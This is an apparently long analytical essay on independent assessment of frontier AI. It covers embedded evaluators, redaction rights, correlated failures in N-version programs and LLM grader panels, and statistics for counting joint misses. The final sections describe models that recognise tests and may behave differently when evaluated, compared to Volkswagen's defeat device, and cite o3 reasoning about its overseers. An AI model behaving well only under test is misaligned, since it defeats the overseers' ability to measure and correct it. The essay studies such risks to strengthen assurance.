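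Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for competitors. In October 2026 it announced that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

The main argument for such closeness is that distant assessors miss things. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants a few outsiders to understand its systems nearly as well as its own staff do, because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. An evaluator who only sends questions to a finished model can't ask why a training run stopped or notice that the engineers no longer use one of their own tests.

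Critics expect the evaluators to grow too close to the companies they assess. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. In the same article by Krywko, Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Psychologists have made a similar argument about accountants. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman, Loewenstein and others that suggests auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, even if they intend to be honest.

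But Chiodo also gives one of the better arguments for letting auditors get close to the people they audit. He says a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. It is hard to see how they could have that access for months without getting to know those people. The Space Shuttle programme faced the same trade-off between close reviewers and distant ones.

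Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is already too close to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can end METR's access at will.

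That last point weakens Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. A bank supervisor may also grow fond of the bankers, but the bank cannot remove the supervisor. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in the company's building, on its computers, for as long as the company allows seems to depend on it operationally in at least one important way.

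The early evidence is mildly encouraging. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR published a review that partly disagreed with the company's own account of how far its models had come. Captured evaluators would have been less likely to publish that. But three weeks is too short for evaluators to form friendships with company staff, and readers can't know whether METR would have written a harsher review from a distance.

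Assessors could also divide the work, with some gathering evidence and interviewing staff inside the company and others, who had never met those staff, drawing the conclusions. This would keep much of the benefit of access while somewhat reducing the influence of friendships on the verdict. However, the outside assessors would still see only what the inside team thought worth passing on.

### The right to publish and the right to redact

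Impartial evaluators can still lose control of their findings before the public sees them. The French technology site Clubic ran a headline saying that Anthropic will be unable to silence the METR team, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company has no veto over the team's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. According to Krywko's description of Amodei's terms, it may redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

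Chiodo thinks that a company which reserves the right to withhold information in its first proposal has already failed on safety. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An unfavourable finding about a frontier model will often rest on proprietary details, so a company could have a permitted reason to redact the evidence for almost any finding it disliked.

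The terms of METR's November 2026 assessment were broader still, allowing Anthropic to redact any non-public information. In return, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR used this right to disclose how heavy the redactions were.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the right to disclose redactions is valuable. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious safety problem, and that an assessor would find such a problem 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the reader should put the chance of a problem at

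0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

Now suppose the company can secretly remove half of the serious findings. A company with a problem then gets a clean report 60% of the time, and the same report leaves the reader at

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 38%

If assessors must mark every important redaction, the figure falls back to 17% when a report is clean and has no such marks. The marks are less informative when a company also redacts a lot for ordinary commercial reasons, because readers can't tell those redactions from the ones that hide a problem.

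Anthropic offered narrower grounds for review in a separate programme earlier in 2026, which let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design studies of roughly 250,000 of people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic (2026), its contracts let it review the results only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The agreements left the researchers otherwise free to publish, explicitly including results inconvenient for the company.

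In each study, Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the conversation categories and told the researchers which ones and why. Most of these categories described how users had got around its safeguards. Anthropic also released the aggregate data, so others can reanalyse it. These are good terms, although a company could use "accuracy" to dispute findings it dislikes and could interpret "confidential information" broadly.

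The programme also shows that a right to publish can be of little use without access to the evidence. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. Some questions that had worked on a public dataset produced misleading categories on Anthropic's data, and Anthropic concedes that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. There were sound privacy reasons for restricting access. But the company's own model produced the evidence, and researchers who are free to publish still cannot report a pattern that the model missed. METR's team had nearly the opposite arrangement, with wide access to the evidence and much less freedom to share it.

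### What laws and pledges require

Few current rules deal with all of this. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which informs outsiders but does not give an assessor access to the developer. Illinois went further in July 2026. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

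The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, test models that could cause large-scale harm. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The second exception allows for the shortage of assessors but gives developers little reason to help end it. Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access after release. The code's publication rules are stricter than those of most arrangements, since signatories normally cannot delay these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

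In the United States, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of it as "police yourselves". Signatories promise to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A thorough inspection and an informal conversation could therefore both satisfy the promise.

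The table sets these terms beside the Gujarat reform and Anthropic's two arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | What protects independence | What the assessor can examine | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat reform | A random draw | A flat fee from a central fund, repeat readings, and later a bonus for accuracy | The factory, on three visits a year | They go to the factory and the regulator |
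| EU code of practice | The developer | Assessors must be external and qualified | The model, including a version with few safeguards for some evaluators | After release, the developer can normally delay publication by 30 business days at most |
| White House accord | The developer | No definition of independence or conflicts of interest | Whether the developer's safety controls work | An independent committee of the board oversees them |
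| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | No equity, and no financial or operational dependence | Much of what an employee can see | METR publishes them, subject to redactions |
| Studies of Claude's usage data | Anthropic, which picked three research groups | Researchers set their own questions | Categories and percentages, but no conversations | Researchers publish them after review on four grounds |

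In every AI arrangement in the table, the company chooses the assessor. Congress could change this. The discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include auditing and embedded evaluators.

Anthropic has also proposed a legislative framework that would limit developers' freedom to choose their evaluators. The Decoder reports that developers of the most capable models would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. The framework includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from shopping for the most lenient one. The evaluator's fee is itself a financial tie, so the rule presumably bars only other ties, and Gujarat's auditors had no known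 ties to the factories besides their fees.

### Pooled fees and an overseer

A common fund could pay assessors, instead of the company they assess. Every large developer could contribute, perhaps in proportion to the computing power it uses, and assessors would receive a fixed amount whatever they concluded. An assessor who angered one company would lose no income, as long as the companies did not control the fund together. The fund would also have to pay for enough time. If it paid for two weeks of work on a question that needed ten, assessors would have to skip some of the work, as assessors in Gujarat did at the old price.

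Donations are another way to avoid taking a client's money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to pay for risk assessments and incident investigations. An evaluator with that much outside funding can keep working if a company stops hosting it. But donors can have interests of their own, including shares in AI companies, and they can stop giving. A levy would be steadier and would make the companies that create the risk pay for examining it. It would probably need a law, since any company could leave a voluntary fund after a bad report.

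With either source of money, an assessor still depends on the developer for access. A developer that doesn't pay METR can still decide not to let it back in. An evaluator whose reputation rests on seeing what others cannot may fear losing access more than losing a fee. Public rules would have to protect access as the Gujarat experiment protected pay, by fixing it before anyone knows the report's findings.

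An overseer could recheck the assessors' work, as the engineering colleges did. It would need access to confidential evidence, so more people would hold each company's secrets, and it would compete with the assessors for scarce experts. It would need fewer experts if it checked only a sample of the work. A small staff could re-run a few tests from each assessment, compare interview notes with the published summary, and ask why a finding in the first draft was missing from the last. The overseer could also rate assessors on accuracy, which an assignment system like the one in Anthropic's framework would need anyway.

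Publication can partly substitute for an overseer. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that when evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and tough, and companies find it harder to get away with using overly friendly ones. Publication costs less than a new institution and doesn't require anyone to agree on who should run one. But it works only for evidence that the company allows out, so heavy redaction keeps outsiders from judging either the evaluator or the company.

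### A trial for AI assessors

Researchers could test much of this directly. There are too few frontier developers to divide into two groups, but an experiment could randomise assessments instead of companies. Each assessment would involve a model, a developer's claim about it and a file of evidence, and the researchers would plant a fault in some of the files. For example, a grader might pass coded harmful answers, or a staff survey might have a leading question. Because the researchers would know where the faults were, they could measure how many each assessor reported, which nobody can do for a real company.

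The researchers would then vary the conditions at random. In some assessments the company would choose the assessor and decide whether to hire them again, and in others a lottery would decide both. The fee would come from the company or from a pool. Some assessors would spend two months among the company's staff, and others would work from documents and calls. Well-paid future work would have to really depend on the client's goodwill, because assessors would have no reason to soften a report for a fictional client.

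Suppose assessors chosen by the company fail to report 29% of the planted faults and assessors chosen by lottery fail to report 6%. That is about the gap in false reports that the Gujarat reform produced. The experiment would need around 42 faulty files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 210 in each if the true effect were half as large. The same files could test selection, payment and closeness at once, because each comparison would use all of them. Testing whether the changes work only in combination, as Duflo and colleagues suspect, would take roughly four times as many files. These figures assume a different assessor for each file. There are too few qualified people for that, so the real numbers would be higher.

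Measuring the harm from a company's power to silence its assessor requires a different method, because the harm occurs after the assessor has reached a conclusion. Before sending a draft to the company, the assessor could publish a cryptographic commitment to it, as a developer can for a model's weights. The assessor would release the draft a year or two later, once the confidential details were no longer sensitive. Anyone could then compare it with the published report and see which findings had been removed and which had only been reworded more politely. Illinois could ask for this from its first audits in 2028, even if no one had settled who should choose or pay the auditors.

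## Do separate checks make separate mistakes?

An assessor whom the developer neither chose nor pays can still miss the same fault as the developer. Every approach to assurance relies at some point on adding another check, such as a second department, a fresh set of test data, another proof checker, or a proof alongside a test. The extra check adds little if it misses the same faults as the existing one. Yet engineers had been designing systems for several years on the assumption that separate checks make unrelated mistakes before anyone tested it in a proper experiment.

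### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used a similar pair for signals. If the two programs disagreed, the aircraft's system disconnected and the railway's signals turned red. But if both programs made the same mistake, they would agree, and neither safeguard would be triggered.

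*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. They all worked from the same specification and had instructions not to discuss it with each other. Each program read a set of radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points would fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. A program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 outputs for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

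The programs were good, with six never failing and the worst failing on just under 1% of inputs. Shape of Code's 2026 blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* gives a calculation that two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if the failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Shared teachers could not explain the result, because students who had never met and lived on opposite sides of the country made errors on the same inputs.

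Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. One condition required checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Some students tested whether the angle at one of the points was zero, but forgot that the points are also in line when the angle is 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the answer when a computer rounds. The researchers did not blame the specification for either mistake. When they asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

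### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They called it a class project with a casual programming process, too few acceptance tests and a problem too small to allow much variety. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into service. They also said their own study gave different results, because the 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

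Knight and Leveson responded in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the UCLA study had counted identical faults, whereas a voting system goes wrong when programs fail at the same time. In their own experiment, faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs had often caused failures on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. They also noted that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ than the six-page specification in their own experiment.

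The experimenters' best answer to their critics was a replication. A group led by NASA tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, was a member of that group. The objection to using students as programmers is harder to dismiss, since all these experiments did so. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but nobody had shown that their mistakes would be less alike. The most experienced real-time programmer in the 1986 experiment wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

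Voting made failures much rarer in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 700 in a million for single programs and 40 in a million for groups of three that vote. If failures had been independent, the individual rates imply that groups of three would have failed about once in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate of a voting group by a factor of about 40.

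### Why isolation is not enough

In 1985 David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee had worked out mathematically why one should expect this. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x, so that θ is high for difficult inputs and low for easy ones. If two teams never communicate, their failures on that one input are independent, and both programs fail with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, written E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

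P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the failure rate of a single program, so two programs that failed independently would fail together at a rate of E[θ]². The actual rate is that square plus the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Teams can follow every isolation rule and still produce programs that fail together, because they are working on the same problem.

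Suppose a check for harmful answers misses 82% of a difficult tenth of cases, perhaps those in code or slang, and 2% of the rest. Overall it misses 0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 2% = 10%. Another team builds a second check in isolation and finds the same cases difficult. The share of harmful answers that gets past both is

0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² ≈ 6.8%

This is the 1% that independence would give plus a variance of about 5.8%. More checks of the same kind help slowly:

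| Number of checks | Harmful answers that all of them miss | If their misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 1% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 1 in 10 billion |

Ten of these checks do slightly worse than two independent ones.

The remedy is to find a check with different weaknesses. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model and argued that using different development methods could make a set of programs more dependable. When different cases are difficult for each check, the covariance between their difficulties replaces the variance in the formula, and it can be negative. Suppose the second check also misses 82% of a difficult tenth and 2% of the rest, but its difficult tenth does not overlap with the first check's. Then only 0.36%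 of harmful answers get past both, fewer than if the checks' misses were independent. A second check that missed half as many harmful answers as the first but had the same weak spot would let 3.4% past both.

When failures are very rare, no feasible amount of testing can show that they are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) imagine programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent. A 100-year test would have only about an 8% chance of detecting a joint failure, and engineers who saw none might well conclude that the programs were independent. AI graders, by contrast, make mistakes often enough for an assessor to count the joint ones.

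### Two arguments for one claim

Safety engineers also combine different kinds of argument, for instance by supporting a claim with both a long test and a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, call each argument a "leg" and calculate how much confidence the second adds.

Littlewood and Wright consider the claim that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The testing leg of the argument is a run of tests without a failure, and it depends on the oracle judging those tests correctly. The verification leg is a proof that the program meets its specification, and it depends on the specification being right. These two assumptions are usually related, because people who misunderstand what a system should do may put the same misunderstanding into both the specification and the oracle. Littlewood and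 Wright represent this in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram with arrows showing which uncertain quantities depend on which, and a table of probabilities for each quantity. An expert fills in the tables, and the network calculates the probability that the claim is false.

In one example, with 4,602 clean tests and a successful proof, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. That cuts the doubt by almost two-thirds, although multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%. But the example favors combining the legs, because its expert believes the oracle is more likely to be wrong if the specification is right (62%) than if the specification is wrong (29%). Littlewood and Wright expect errors in the two to occur together in practice. If the relationship in their formula is reversed, with its strength and everything else unchanged, the two legs together leave about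 9% doubt. In another of their examples, where errors in the specification and oracle do tend to occur together, adding the proof to the tests reduces the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

Adding the second leg can even lower confidence. In one case, an expert starts out 80% confident in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and clean tests alone to 99.96%. But when the proof succeeds after the clean tests, confidence falls to 96.7%.

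This happens because the expert was almost certain beforehand that the specification was right, but gave the program only about a 1% chance of being free of faults. The proof should therefore nearly always have failed if the specification was correct, whereas the model assumes that it always succeeds if the specification is wrong. So when the proof succeeds, the expert begins to suspect the specification, and also the oracle, whose errors tend to accompany errors in the specification. The clean tests are weak evidence if the oracle is wrong. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of these beliefs may be unrealistic, and take no position on whether real experts would ever be in this situation. But someone assessing an AI system could meet a simple version of it. If a grader used as a second check approves every answer, including several that the assessor thought were borderline, the most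 likely explanation may be that the grader is broken.

Their network needs 12 numbers from the expert even in this simplified form. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer easier arithmetic. Suppose testing leaves 5% doubt that a program is free of a certain fault, and an automated analysis of its code leaves 10%. If these doubts are independent, the two checks together leave 0.5%. If the doubts overlap as much as possible, the checks leave 5%, and the code analysis has added nothing. Engineers who don't know which case is closer to the truth can calculate both figures and see whether the difference would change their decision.

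Bloomfield and Rushby treat independence as a claim that itself needs evidence, and they multiply the combined confidence by their confidence in that claim. With 90% confidence in independence, the example comes to 99.5% × 90%, or about 89.5%. This seems too harsh, because testing alone gives 95%, and it doesn't become worthless if the code analysis duplicates it. One could instead allow a 10% chance of complete overlap, which gives a doubt of 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or just under 1%, nearly double the 0.5% doubt if independence were certain.

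Bloomfield and Rushby, too, recommend a belief network when one piece of evidence depends on another in a more complicated way. In their example, a faulty program has a 33% chance of passing its tests, largely because the oracle is poor. The chance falls to 13% if the engineers first require a specification that is easy to test against, which tends to produce a better oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they invented these probabilities, and think the exercise is useful mainly for showing which part of an argument most needs work.

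### Programs by different AI models

Writing many versions of a program used to require many programmers, but AI agents can now do it cheaply. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with five agent systems and 23 models, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each model wrote the missile program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests.

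More than half of the 48 programs then handled all one million inputs without a failure. Two or more of the others failed on the same input 429 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 115 times. In 158 pairs, the two programs were written by different agent systems and each had failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

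Most of the shared failures came from one geometry error. The program had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many of the models calculated the circle that passes through all three. These circles are the same for some triangles, but for a long, flat triangle the circle through the corners is far too big. Changing the company, model or programming language did not reliably remove the error.

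Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Of the 17,296 groups, 68% never failed. The others averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. Voting removed nearly all the mistakes that were peculiar to one program but left the common one almost intact. The experiment covers a single small problem. Ron and colleagues also trace many of the joint failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a clearer specification might have led to fewer of them.

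### AI graders that agree on the wrong answer

Assessors increasingly use language models to grade answers, and they may choose a grader from another company to avoid favouritism. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how much models from different companies differ, first comparing 71 models from a public leaderboard on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

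Some of this agreement would occur between any two test-takers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and an answer key can contain errors. But that explains less well why the more accurate models agreed more when they were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs. The errors of two good graders from rival companies may therefore overlap more than those of two mediocre graders.

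Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as graders in place of the answer key. Each grader overstated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The overstatement was largest for models from the grader's own company. Graders also understated the scores of models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong.

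Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this favouritism more carefully. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on whether they got a question right 82% of the time by luck alone, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. A fairer measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

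κ is 0 for models that agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 for models that always agree. If the two models in the example agreed 91% of the time, κ would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this formula by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for each model's confidence.

Researchers had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One grader from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Excluding a model from grading itself, as many leaderboards do, would not have prevented this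 bias.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These models are now old, and a correlation does not show what causes the similarity. Still, two research groups found the same pattern using different measures, which gives reason to doubt that better graders will also be more independent.

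### How many votes a panel is worth

Some assessors use a whole panel of graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the overlap between graders into a number of independent votes. For k graders whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more graders with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

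All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent graders of the same quality. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. On two similar datasets, the best member clearly beat the panel.

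Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as model errors are probably defensible readings. But Kohli found that difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on these questions. The questions that are hard for models seem to differ from those that are hard for people. If so, a human grader may add more to an AI panel than another AI would, even if the human is no more accurate.

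*SynthAVE* (2026), a project to label products for online shops, found a similar overlap in a larger panel. Its 21 graders, some of which were models from the same family given different instructions, were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so choosing a different family reduced the overlap more than rewriting the instructions did. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one was more accurate than any of its members. A panel can be useful even with heavy overlap, but people making an assurance argument should not count 21 agreeing graders as 21 independent pieces of evidence.

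### Counting joint misses

An assessor who wants credit for two checks can measure their overlap directly, without a theory of why they fail. For two graders of dangerous answers, this requires a set of answers that human experts have found to be harmful, preferably without seeing either grader's verdict. Both graders then mark every answer. With 1,000 harmful answers and the difficulties in the earlier example, the results would look like this:

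| | Grader B catches it | Grader B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A catches it | 868 | 32 |
| Grader A misses it | 32 | 68 |

Each grader misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful answers, so if their mistakes were independent, about 10 answers would be missed by both. The assessor finds 68 and should use that number, with a margin of about 16 either way. By Kohli's formula, the two graders are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes. If a random sample of 299 harmful answers included none that both graders missed, the assessor could be 95% confident that at most 1% of harmful answers are missed by both.

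The assessor should also break the count down by type of request. In the example, the two graders together miss 67% of the difficult tenth of requests and almost none of the rest. An attacker who discovers which requests are difficult will send mostly those, and the average miss rate of 6.8% will then be far too low.

The same method works for people. An overseer can plant known faults in a set of documents or programs and record which ones each review team finds. If two teams miss the same faults, their separate managers and budgets have not made their errors independent. Sion and April planted faults in this way to compare a builder's tests with a newcomer's.

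Overlap between a grader's mistakes and those of the model it grades matters even more, because every harmful answer the grader has to catch is one where the model has already failed. Suppose the model's failures are concentrated in the same difficult tenth of requests as the grader's. A grader that misses 10% of harmful answers on an ordinary mixture of requests will then miss about 68% of this model's harmful answers. After 3,000 tests with no harmful answer reported, the upper bound on the model's failure rate would be about 0.31%, rather than the 0.11% that a 10% miss rate suggests. That is about three times the developer's claimed rate of 1 in 1,000, so the tests would not support the claim.

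Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating the error rate for each pair of model and grader against known correct answers. For a safety test, the assessor needs harmful answers from the model under test that were found without the grader's help. Human experts can look for them in a random sample of the answers the grader approved, with a larger sample from the types of request that graders often misjudge. The assessor can add failures from earlier versions of the model if the new version is similar. A very safe model will produce few harmful answers, in which case the assessor can report the bound twice, once assuming independent errors and once assuming heavy overlap, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for other arguments.

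These measurements apply only to the versions of the model and the grader that the assessor compared. If a developer replaces a grader with a more accurate one, the new grader's miss rate will probably be lower, but the findings of Kim, Goel and their colleagues suggest that its remaining mistakes may be more like those of the model it grades. The assessor therefore has to count the joint misses again after an upgrade.

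## Does a model behave the same when it is being tested?

When an assessor counts the mistakes that two graders share, the only answers available are those the model gave during testing. If the model answers customers differently, then even with unrelated graders, fresh questions and a disinterested tester, the assessment will accurately measure the model's behavior in tests but not its behavior with customers.

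Suppose a model recognises 95% of the 3,000 dangerous requests as tests and refuses all of those, regardless of how it would respond to a customer. Only the other 150 requests are evidence about ordinary use. If the model refuses those too, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it helps with at most 2% of real dangerous requests, which is twenty times the claimed limit. Supporting the original claim of 0.1% would take 60,000 tests if the model still recognised 95% of them.

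### Cars that recognised the test

In September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, puts the number of cars at nearly half a million. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure, according to the notice of violation quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. An honest laboratory with accurate instruments would still have passed them, because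 the controls were fully on during the test.

Someone had to write that software, but a learned system can pick up a similar habit from training. Developers reward a model for answers that a grader approves, often on exercises with recognisable features such as exam-style wording or invented company names. If good behaviour earns rewards mainly where those features occur, the model may link the two, as the bear detector linked bears with snow. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's model o3, after training meant only to improve its abilities, began to reason about how people were grading and overseeing it.

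Models also learn about evaluations from text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by Deckenbach and colleagues that this knowledge may make models behave more safely even if they never mention a test.

### The same tasks from different people

A model may respond to who is testing it as well as to the test itself. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, examined this in *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers used Claude Code, which gives the model the user's email address. They kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's identity, using 70 prominent people in AI, 70 invented people at the same organisations, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the public.

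Claude Sonnet 5 predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems and answered borderline harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded other answers. Each identity received about 100 items per task. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident in its predictions of its own behaviour with the prominent AI figures than with the public, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10 and reasoned before answering borderline requests 10 percentage points more often. The invented employees of AI organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

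Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points. But it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion and 8.1 points more likely to give her what she asked for. A safety researcher might therefore find a model less confident about its own behaviour and more willing to provide risky material than a customer would.

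Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. 22 of the models were less confident when the user had her name, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning traces. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The newest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. This decline among newer models may not hold for every kind of test, since Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than its earlier models had.

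These effects are small, and most concern what a model predicts about itself. The researchers also chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. Outright refusals were about equally common for prominent AI figures and the public, which is reassuring for the test of dangerous requests. However, with roughly 7,000 answers per group, the study could not reliably detect a difference of one answer in a thousand. As a simple precaution, an assessor can test from ordinary accounts and repeat some requests under other names. Evaluators who work inside a company on its equipment may be giving the model the kind of cue that Transluce studied.

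### How well models recognise tests

Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each of the three closed families did best. In 2025, using a different set of transcripts, Needham and colleagues had measured scores of up to 83% overall and up to 95% on agents' tasks.

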